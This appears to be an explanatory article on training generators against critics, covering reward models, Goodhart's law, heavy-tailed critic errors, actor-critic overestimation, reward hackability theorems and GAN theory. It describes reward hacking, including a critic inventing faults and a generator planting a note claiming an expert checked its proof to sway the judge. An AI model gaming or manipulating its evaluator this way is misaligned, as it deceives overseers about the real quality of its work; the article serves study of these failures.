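# Generator and critic systems trained against each other: learning what the critic rewards instead of what is true

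## What are the generator and the critic, and what is the critic meant to track?

Many AI systems learn from a score that another system gives them. The system that learns, called the generator, produces outputs such as images, game moves or answers to questions. The critic gives each output a number or a verdict, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator so that its later outputs score higher. Designers build such pairs when they want a quality that they cannot write as a formula or check by hand millions of times, such as the validity of a proof or the realism of a picture. That quality is the target, and the critic's score is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the target during training.

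The training algorithm has access to the target only through the score. It adjusts the generator to raise the score, and whether the outputs also improve depends on how well the score matches the target on the outputs the generator comes to produce.

Suppose a language model writes solutions to maths problems and a second language model marks them using only the problem and the solution, without an answer key. The solver is the generator, the marker is the critic, and the target is correctness. A critic that reads an output and gives a verdict on it, as this one does, is called a judge. An answer key would supply ground truth, meaning a direct check of the target.

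In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a generator and critic that they built at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their critic marks proofs without an answer key, because flawed reasoning can end in a correct number and a theorem to be proved often has no final number to compare. It reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but details are wrong or missing, and 0 if it contains a fatal error. To train this critic, they collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to mark a random sample. The mathematicians' marks are an anchor, meaning information about the target that comes from outside the generator and the critic.

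"Generator" and "critic" are roles, and one model can play both. DeepSeek trained its critic with a separate reward, which was higher the closer the critic's mark came to an expert's. Shao and colleagues saw that the critic could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right mark while listing faults that did not exist. So they trained another model to check the listed faults. This model supplied part of the critic's reward and also measured the quality of its analyses, so the reported rise in average quality from 0.85 to 0.96 is itself based on a critic's scores.

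The usual way to train the generator is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward for each, and adjusts to get more reward. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that receives a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the desired temperature. At first its policy switches the heater on and off at random, but after training it turns the heater on when the room is cold. When the generator is a language model, the model is the policy and an action is usually a whole answer.

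A critic can also steer outputs without any training. In best-of-n sampling, one draws n outputs and keeps the one that the critic scores highest; the solver might write sixteen solutions and hand in the marker's favourite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats reinforcement learning and best-of-n as the two typical ways to optimise against a learned reward, and measures how far each moves the generator by the KL divergence. For a new distribution of outputs P and a starting distribution Q, this is

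KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as the new generator favours outputs that the old one rarely produced. Designers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward, so that the generator pays for moving away from its starting point.

### Where information about the target enters

The same three parts appear in systems that otherwise have little in common. For each system, it is useful to ask how the critic gets any information about the target.

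*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator turns random noise into data such as images. Its critic, called the discriminator, estimates the probability that an image came from the training data and not from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, since each trains against the other. The discriminator is meant to track resemblance to the real data. Only the discriminator receives real images, and the generator learns from how the discriminator's output responds to the images it generates.

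Actor-critic methods are an older family within reinforcement learning. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation or action. The designer wants the critic to track the reward that the environment will actually give, such as points in a game, and the critic learns from the rewards already received. Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, noticed that this has the same structure as a GAN. In both, only the evaluating model has direct access to the outside information, and the acting model learns from the evaluating model's signals.

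Pfau and Vinyals also qualify the parallel, noting that some actor-critic methods use the value estimate only as a baseline, subtracting it from actual rewards to make learning less noisy. A poor estimate is then fairly harmless because the actual rewards still guide the policy. But when the algorithm trains the policy to raise the estimate itself, a wrong estimate can produce a bad policy, which may never visit the situations that would expose the error.

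For many tasks nobody can write down a reward at all. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned one from people instead. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A neural network then assigned rewards to the behaviour in such a way that the clip with the higher total was the likelier choice:

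probability of preferring clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. This network is a reward model, and it is the critic. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Learning from human judgements was not new in 2017 (Lambert traces it to earlier work such as TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions), but Christiano and colleagues made it work with deep networks and much more complex behaviour. From 2019 researchers applied the approach to language models, with people comparing written answers, and it later went into the training of ChatGPT.

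Information about the target comes from the comparisons here, and it is limited. Lambert notes that the preferred answer is often just the better of the two on offer, and both may be wrong. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models generally as proxies for the designer's objective. It also reports that when the data consist of expert demonstrations instead of comparisons, one way of learning a reward is mathematically the same as training a GAN whose discriminator has the reward function built into it.

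The language-model judge in the maths example has the weakest link to its target. Unless someone trains it on marked examples, its only information about correctness comes from its earlier training and the instructions in its prompt. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that replacing human annotators with such a judge moves the problem elsewhere, because the generator then learns from one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. They also criticise automatic checkers that compare the final answer with a key, since these ignore the steps that led to it. Such a checker may be nearly perfect if the designer wants only correct answers, but if the designer wants valid reasoning, it makes a mistake whenever it passes a lucky guess.

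### Four arrangements

Systems also differ in whether information about the target keeps arriving while the generator changes.

With a fixed critic, designers build the critic first and do not change it while the generator trains. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes this set-up in three parts: a "gold" reward that nobody observes, a proxy (the critic) fitted to M pairwise comparisons, and a policy (the generator) that maximises the proxy while its KL divergence from the starting model stays within a budget K. The critic is based only on those M comparisons, however far the policy moves during training.

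Designers can instead retrain the critic using an outside reference, such as human judgments or real images. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel: the policy acted, people compared recent clips of its behavior, and the reward model updated on their answers. A GAN's discriminator likewise gets real images alongside the generator's latest ones. Updating the generator and the critic within one training process is called co-training.

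A generator and critic can also learn only from each other, without an anchor. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies a loop in which a single model writes answers to school maths problems, marks them without an answer key, and trains on its own verdicts, so that answers it accepted become more likely and answers it rejected less so. Training can also be partly anchored. In the last two rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts' marks with labels that the models produced by reading each proof many times and cross-checking the faults they reported. Experts still checked the quality of these labels and found that the labels agreed well with their own judgement.

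The remaining arrangement, debate, adds an opponent that argues to the judge against the generator's answer. The opponent doesn't need an answer key either. The idea is that it may point out an error the judge would have missed alone.

### The critic–truth gap

A critic that accepts or rejects outputs can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong output that it accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example of each from a set of 500 maths problems. On one problem, a model had to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... − 100 but wrote out a different sum, and a language-model judge accepted the solution. On another, the model answered 0.028672, and a rule-based checker rejected it because the answer key gave the same number as a fraction, 448/15625.

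The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the critic accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Neither rate measures how much the critic overrates the generator overall. The critic–truth gap, which is the share of outputs that the critic accepts minus the share that are correct, can be used for that.

Zhou derives the gap from the two error rates in a couple of lines. The critic accepts the correct outputs that it does not wrongly reject, together with the wrong ones that slip through:

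share accepted = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate.

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides leaves

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate.

This follows from arithmetic and holds for any critic that accepts or rejects answers. Suppose the maths solver gives 100 answers, 40 of them correct, and the marker accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It passes 36 correct and 18 wrong answers, 54 in all, so the gap between the acceptance rate and the solver's accuracy is 14 points. If training then makes the wrong answers more persuasive without correcting any, and the marker accepts 80% of them, it passes 84 answers and the gap grows to 44 points.

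| | Before training | Wrong answers become more persuasive | Solver really improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 3 of 10 |
| Total accepted | 54 | 84 | 84 |
| Critic–truth gap | 14 points | 44 points | −6 points |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 67% | 43% | 96% |

The pass rate in the last column does not show whether the solver learned any mathematics. The marker would also have passed 84 answers if its error rates had stayed the same and the solver had gone from 40 correct answers to 90.

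Checking whether a critic rewards what is true requires ground truth for at least a sample of outputs. Zhou compares each final answer with the known solution, a check he calls a hidden anchor. The judge never receives this comparison, and it plays no part in training. An anchor can therefore be used to audit a critic as well as to train one.

The identity also limits the gap. A critic can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, and it reaches that limit when it accepts everything. The limit is 60 points for a generator that gets 40 of 100 answers right, and 10 points for one that gets 90 right.

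But a small gap is weak evidence of a good critic, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. If 40 of 100 answers are correct, a critic that accepts 20% of the wrong answers and rejects 30% of the correct ones has a gap of zero, even though it misjudges 24 answers. The gap can also be negative. On the 500 problems above, the rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, so its gap was −10.4 points. The language-model judge wrongly accepted 168 and wrongly rejected 81, a gap of 17.4 points in the generator's favour.

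The jump from 30% to 80% in the worked example is invented, but differences that large do occur. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, cites a judge without an answer key that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. Its false-positive rate was therefore 32% for the weak generator and 83% for the strong one. This doesn't show what training would do, because the comparison isn't of one generator before and after training against the judge. It does show that an error rate measured on one generator's outputs may be badly wrong for another's. The judge's errors also varied with the difficulty of the problem. It rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest.

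## Why does optimising against a critic select for its mistakes?

A critic's error rate on a random sample of outputs is a poor guide to how well it will work in training, because training and best-of-n sampling both favour outputs that the critic scores highly. An output can score highly because it is good or because the critic overrates it, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. The selected outputs are therefore usually both better and more overrated than average.

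### Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to control something. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, identifies his *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience* as the first reference to the law. Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."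 For a generator, the target is the critic's score.

The law covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four, which often occur together.

In the regressional case, the score is the true quality plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for favourable noise. If a maths solver writes sixteen solutions and submits the one the marker scores highest, that score is probably due partly to luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.

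The extremal case arises when optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Suppose a critic was trained on solutions of five to thirty lines, among which the longer ones were more complete. It may then give its highest score to a solution of three hundred lines, although its training data contained none that long. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, the critic has learned too simple a rule, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In the other, the rule is right for ordinary outputs, but the relationship itself changes beyond them, as when a wind gauge under-reads at speeds above those it was built for.

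Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that is correlated with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

In adversarial Goodhart, a second agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill them. Similarly, a generator might add a note to its solution telling the critic that an expert has already checked the proof. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves the term for a generator that actively manipulates its critic. It describes its own 2022 models as unlikely to be capable of this, and warns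 that its measurements might not apply to models that are.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this grouping because the regressional case doesn't resemble what the original law was about, and a definition wide enough to include it becomes very broad. The objection has some force, since the noise was there before anyone applied pressure. But the central banks had chosen the measures with the best records, and some of those records were presumably lucky, so the measures were likely to do a little worse later even if nobody had reacted to the targets.

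### Selecting on a noisy score

The regressional case can be solved exactly. The critic's score for an output is S = Q + E, where Q is the output's true quality and E is the critic's error. Suppose Q and E are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variances σ_Q² and σ_E². The critic is then unbiased, since its errors average zero over all outputs.

For normal variables, the expected value of Q at a given score is a straight line through the origin with slope cov(Q, S) / var(S). Because Q and E are independent, cov(Q, S) is just σ_Q², and var(S) is σ_Q² + σ_E². So

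E[Q | S = s] = s × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²).

The expected quality of a selected output is its score times the quality's share of the variance. The rest of the score is error.

If quality and error each have variance 1, the scores have standard deviation √2. The largest of 100 standard normal values is about 2.51 on average, so the highest-scoring of 100 outputs scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. On average, half of that, about 1.77, is quality and the other half is error.

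| Outputs drawn | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's error | Quality if one could select on quality itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

An unbiased critic overrates the winner by this much because many combinations of quality and error add up to 3.55. An output of quality 3.55 that the critic scores without error would reach that total, but outputs that good are extremely rare. A quality of 1.77 with an error of 1.77 is about 23 times as likely, because two fairly unusual values together are more probable than one very unusual value.

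A less accurate critic gives higher top scores. If the variance of the error is 9 instead of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs scores about 7.93 but has a quality of only 0.79. Someone comparing the two critics by their top scores would therefore choose the less accurate one.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to beat, using Bayes' rule, which here means multiplying each score by the share of the scores' variance that comes from quality. This corrects the estimate of quality, but multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change which output ranks first. The correction only improves the choice when the critic is more reliable on some outputs than on others. For example, suppose quality has mean 0 and variance 1. An output that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1.5, so it is a better pick than one that scores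 4 with an error variance of 4, whose expected quality is 0.8.

In this model more selection always brings more quality, at a discount. So the regressional mechanism explains why a critic overrates the outputs it selects, but it can't explain over-optimisation, where quality eventually falls. Dropping the assumption of independence doesn't help much. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the case where quality and error are normal but correlated, with covariance c. The quality's share of a high score becomes

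(σ_Q² + c) / (σ_Q² + σ_E² + 2c).

They assume that quality varies more than error does, which makes the share positive. If error varies more and c is negative enough, the share can be negative, but then the critic was ranking outputs backwards from the start. As long as everything is normally distributed, a critic that is useful on ordinary outputs stays useful, on average, at any score.

The critic's score becomes less informative among the highest-scoring outputs. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the correlation between score and quality among outputs scoring above a threshold m shrinks towards zero as m grows. If quality and the critic's error are independent and each has unit variance, the correlation is 0.71 over all outputs and roughly √2/m above a high threshold, or about 0.14 when m is 10. They call this benign Goodhart because expected quality keeps rising as the correlation approaches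 zero.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The result depends heavily on how often the critic makes very large errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Incomes and insurance losses are common examples. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is very large, whereas with normally distributed quantities both usually contribute.

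Suppose a critic's score is again quality plus an independent error, and we keep only outputs that score at least t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger technical sense) and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of the remaining outputs returns to the average without selection as t goes to infinity. It also proves that if the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper bound, the expected quality grows without limit instead.

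Suppose a critic's score is an output's quality plus an error, where quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x². An average output needs an error of 100 to score 100. An output one unit better needs an error of 99, which makes it only about 2% more likely to reach that score, so reaching it is very little evidence of quality. If the error were also normal with mean 0 and variance 1, an output one unit better would be about 15,000 times as likely to reach even a score of 10.

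| Outputs kept | Average quality, normal errors | Average quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 17% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Top 0.01% | 2.8 | 0.02 |

With heavy-tailed errors, mild selection works nearly as well as it does with normally distributed ones, but severe selection loses almost all of the gain from mild selection. The critic is the same in every row, and its errors are unrelated to quality.

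Penalising the generator for its KL divergence from the starting model does not necessarily prevent this. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, some generators reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They do so by very rarely producing extremely overrated outputs. In the example above, outputs with an error over a million occur once in a trillion draws. A generator that produced them once in 100,000 draws would have an average score about 20 higher and a KL divergence of only about 0.00015, while its average quality would hardly change.

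How bad the outcome gets depends on which outputs the critic misjudges most. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case by placing the largest errors on the worst outputs, as when a judge overrates empty but confident answers the most. Expected quality then falls below the average to its minimum. In one version of their example, doubling the threshold cuts expected quality to a quarter.

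To test whether real critics have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) and 16,000 strings written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, with one ambiguous result on the random strings. They also ran a search algorithm to find strings with extreme scores. The best of these was so improbable that a generator using it in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average score. This is decent evidence against catastrophic tails in those two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and the test measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors.

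If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, optimisation shouldn't reduce quality, yet experiments with reward models find that it does. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and quality are not independent. They note that optimisation can still fail when the critic's errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose the critic misjudges only mediocre outputs, those with quality between −1 and 1. If its errors are widely spread, nearly all the very high scores belong to mediocre outputs, so strict selection cannot push expected quality above 1.

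### Overrated actions in actor-critic learning

Researchers described reinforcement learning's version of the selection problem in the early 1990s. Suppose an agent can take ten actions that are all worth exactly 0, and its critic estimates each value with an independent normal error of variance 1. The estimates average about 0, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate overestimates its value by about 1.54 on average.

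The choice itself does no harm here, since the actions are equally good. The trouble starts when the algorithm uses the inflated number to train the critic further. In Q-learning, a standard method, the critic learns the value of an action from the target

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it arrives in, and the maximum is the critic's estimate for the best next action a′. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A situation with ten poorly understood actions worth 0 will look as if it were worth 1.54, and the agent will learn to prefer it to one with a single, well-understood action worth 1.

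The error can also accumulate, because each estimate becomes part of the target for the one before it. If every step added an inflation of 1.54 and γ were 0.99, the estimates would settle about 152 above the truth.

In actor-critic methods for robots, the actor gradually changes its action in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate, rather than comparing a list of actions. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that this inflates the estimates too. They compare the action reached by a small step that follows the critic's estimate with the action reached by a small step that follows the true value. The first action's estimated value is at least as high as the second's, and its true value is no higher. So if the critic doesn't underrate the second action, it overrates the first or at best gets it right. In two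 simulated walking tasks, they also compared the critic's estimates with the rewards that the policy went on to collect, and found clear overestimation.

Their remedy uses two critics. The actor follows the first, and the target for both uses the lower of their two estimates:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).

In the ten-action example, the first critic overrates its top-rated action by 1.54 on average, but a second critic with independent errors is no more likely to overrate that action than any other. The lower of the two estimates averages about −0.05, which is close to the true value. In practice the two critics learn from the same experience and share a target, so their errors overlap and the correction is weaker. Taking the minimum may also underrate some actions, but Fujimoto and colleagues consider this much less harmful than overrating them, because the policy selects overrated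 actions and spreads their errors, while it avoids underrated ones.

The reward r in the target is as important as the second critic. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the critic's estimate equals the discounted sum of future rewards minus the discounted sum of the errors left over at each step. The rewards come from the environment, so an agent that pursues an overrated action soon collects data on the rewards it brings. Training on that data reduces the error, but only for actions the agent tries. A language-model judge with no answer key gets no such correction, because when a solver finds an argument the judge overrates, the only feedback is the judge's approval.

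### Is any imperfect proxy safe to optimise?

An incomplete proxy would still be harmless if raising it never lowered the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. They define a proxy and a true reward as hackable on a set of policies if the two rewards rank any pair of policies in the set in strictly opposite order, and as unhackable otherwise.

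Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, but none for the kitchen, is unhackable. This means that no set of clean rooms scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the clean bedroom and kitchen.

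The first proxy is no longer safe once the robot is allowed to act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and cleans nothing else earns 0.5 on both measures. A robot that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so it ranks below the first robot on the proxy but above it on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally in environments with finitely many states and actions, where rewards depend only on the current state and action. Their theorem requires the set of policies to contain an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and all sufficiently small variations on it. If a proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same value, then they rank all the policies in the set identically.

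A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the (discounted) number of visits, so it is a linear function of the visit counts. If two linear functions don't increase in exactly the same direction, there is always a direction in which one rises and the other falls. In an open set of policies, the policy can move a little way in that direction.

The result holds even among good policies, because the set of policies whose proxy value is within a small distance of the best also contains an open set. The same is true of nearly deterministic policies. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues found that useful unhackable proxies always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to this theorem the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. It also studies agents that plan inside a learned simulator,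 where the reward may be correct but the predicted consequences are wrong. On policy sets containing an open set, such errors nearly always reverse the order of some pair of policies. On finite sets, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward also don't guarantee a safe simulator.

These theorems establish that a misranked pair of policies exists, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also ignores size, so a pair whose true values differ by a millionth counts as much as one whose values differ enormously. It is also symmetric between the proxy and the true reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot's proxy would count as hackable because some policy that neglects the dishes solves climate change, although no one needs to worry about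 the robot missing that policy.

A limited optimiser passes through a finite number of policies, and a proxy may well rank all of them correctly, especially if training stops early. But the designer can't infer this from the form of the proxy, and usually doesn't know in advance which policies training will visit. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

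*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition of reward hacking that is closer to what people usually mean. Given a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. The independent heavy-tailed errors above wouldn't count, since selection only returns quality to its starting level, but the case where the worst outputs receive the largest errors would.

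### Overfitting, adversarial examples and real improvement

Optimising against a critic resembles ordinary overfitting, and both involve selection on noise. A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training sample, and testing it on fresh data from the same source can detect this. A critic can pass that test and still fail when a generator is trained against it, because training changes the outputs the critic judges. Suppose the critic judges 10,000 fresh outputs from the starting generator and accepts only ten wrong ones, all of which use the same misleading argument. If the generator then learns to use this argument every time, a fault that affected one output in a thousand will affect all of them.

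Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, argues that the analogy with Goodhart's law is loose, because under Goodhart's law nobody is trying to find an input on which the system does badly. The system selects an input to maximise something, and may or may not misjudge it. The post's example of an attack is a classifier that is 99% accurate and an attacker with an unrelated classifier that is 99.9% accurate. When the two disagree, the first is wrong about ten times out of eleven, so the attacker only has to look for disagreements.

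A generator in training has no such second opinion, and it finds only the critic's errors that raise its score and that its own outputs can trigger. The strings that Kwa and colleagues found by search, for example, fooled the reward model to some degree, but Llama would practically never write them. A critic that resists such attacks may still overrate long answers, which any generator can produce.

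Gaming a critic and getting better both raise the score, and both may involve the generator responding to a feature that the critic favours. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish them by cause and effect. They imagine a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people more skilled, applicants who contribute more to get the job become better engineers. If skilled people merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise an applicant's rating but not their skill. The company's data from before applicants reacted to the screening may look the same in both cases.

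Miller and colleagues measure improvement as the average change in true quality after people respond to the rule. If the change is positive, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise, they call it gaming. For the maths solver, the rule might reward solutions that include a check of each step. If writing out the checks leads the solver to find and correct its mistakes, more of its answers will be right. But if correct solutions merely happened to contain more checks, the solver can learn to add claims that everything has been verified.

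Miller and colleagues show that whether a scoring rule leads to improvement or gaming depends on how much effort it takes to change each feature, as well as on which features cause quality. An exam mark is an effect of knowledge, not a cause, but exams can still make students learn if studying is an easier way to a high mark than cheating. In their mathematical version, study affects knowledge and knowledge affects the mark. A rule based on the mark alone still produces improvement if changing study and mark together takes less effort than changing the mark alone. For a generator, the comparable effort is the amount of training needed to find each way of scoring higher. Learning to write that a proof has been checked probably takes less training than learning to check it.

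They also prove that designing rules that reliably encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering which features cause which. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to build a good critic from correlations in a fixed set of marked outputs. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) is more encouraging. It considers a decision-maker who doesn't know at first which features affect the outcome, but learns this from how people respond to the rule. A designer could do something similar with a generator by rewarding longer solutions for a while and checking the answers against a key. If the solutions get longer but no more accurate, length was only correlated with accuracy.

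## What does a generator learn when both sides are trained, as in a GAN?

If a generator finds an output that a fixed critic scores too highly, the score stays too high. In a GAN the critic keeps training too, so it can lower the score of whatever the generator overproduces. In theory this leads the generator to match the distribution of the training data exactly, but the GANs of the 2010s often produced too few kinds of image or failed to converge.

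### The ideal game

Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image x is real. Goodfellow and colleagues define a single quantity that the discriminator learns to raise and the generator learns to lower:

V = E_data[log D(x)] + E_gen[log(1 − D(x))].

The first term averages over real images and the second over generated ones. V is high when the discriminator gives real images numbers near 1 and generated images numbers near 0.

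To find the best discriminator for a given generator, let p_data(x) and p_gen(x) be the probability densities of the image x among real and generated images. That image contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p_data(x)/D(x) = p_gen(x)/(1 − D(x)), so

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)).

The best discriminator's score for an image depends on how common that kind of image is in the real data compared with the generator's output. Suppose half of the real images show cats and half show dogs, while a generator produces flawless pictures, of which 90% show cats and 10% show dogs. The best discriminator gives cats 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36 and dogs 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. The generator can therefore raise its score by producing more dogs, which brings its output closer to the real data. When dogs make up half of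 its output, both scores are 0.5 and it gains nothing by changing the mix.

Substituting D* into V gives

V = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p_data, p_gen).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from an equal mixture of both. It is zero only when they are identical, so only a generator that matches the real data exactly can bring V down to −log 4. Goodfellow and colleagues also prove that training converges to this minimum if the discriminator becomes optimal after every generator update and each update improves the generator's distribution directly.

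The real images enter V only through its first term, which the generator can't affect. Without that term, the best discriminator would give every image 0, and the generator would have no target.

Real systems don't meet the conditions of the proof. The discriminator is a network of limited size, trained on a finite set of real images. Goodfellow and colleagues updated it only once per generator update, because training it fully each time would have taken too much computation. Training also changes the generator's distribution only indirectly, by adjusting the parameters of a network.

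### What a limited discriminator misses

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, worked out what a discriminator with p parameters can detect. They replace the logarithm in V with a general function φ and measure the distance between two distributions μ and ν by how well the best such discriminator does:

d(μ, ν) = max over D of E_μ[φ(D(x))] + E_ν[φ(1 − D(x))] − 2φ(1/2).

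The last term subtracts the score a discriminator would get by always outputting 1/2, so a distance of zero means no discriminator of this size does better than guessing.

Now let μ be the real distribution, and draw m images from it. Let μ̂ be the distribution that produces only those m images, each equally often. Arora and colleagues prove that there is a constant c such that, whenever

m ≥ c p Δ² log(L L_φ p / ε) / ε²,

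the distance d(μ, μ̂) is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − exp(−p). Here φ takes values between −Δ and Δ, L_φ limits how steeply φ can change, and L limits how fast the discriminator's output can change with its parameters.

A generator that produces only about p/ε² different images, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, can match the real distribution's average score to within ε on every discriminator with p parameters. Such discriminators can differ from one another in only so many ways, so a large enough sample gives all of them nearly the same averages as the full distribution. More real images don't help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's capacity. A discriminator of unlimited capacity could tell the sample from the full distribution. For example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a normal distribution and any finite sample from it is log 2, the largest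 value it can take.

The theorem shows that such a solution exists, but not that training finds it. The number of images it allows is also large. For a discriminator with p = 1 million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million, and few users would notice that a generator was limited to that many images.

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) measured how varied the output of real GANs was, using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. In general, about √N draws from N equally likely items will probably include a duplicate. So if batches of s images often contain duplicates, the generator's support, meaning the set of images it can produce, probably contains about s² images. For each batch, a program picked out the 20 most similar pairs, and Arora and Zhang looked among these for pairs that a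 person would consider the same picture.

| Generator | Training images | Batch size at which duplicates are likely | Implied support |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | over 200,000 | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, faces | over 200,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes | 5,000 | 500 | 250,000 |
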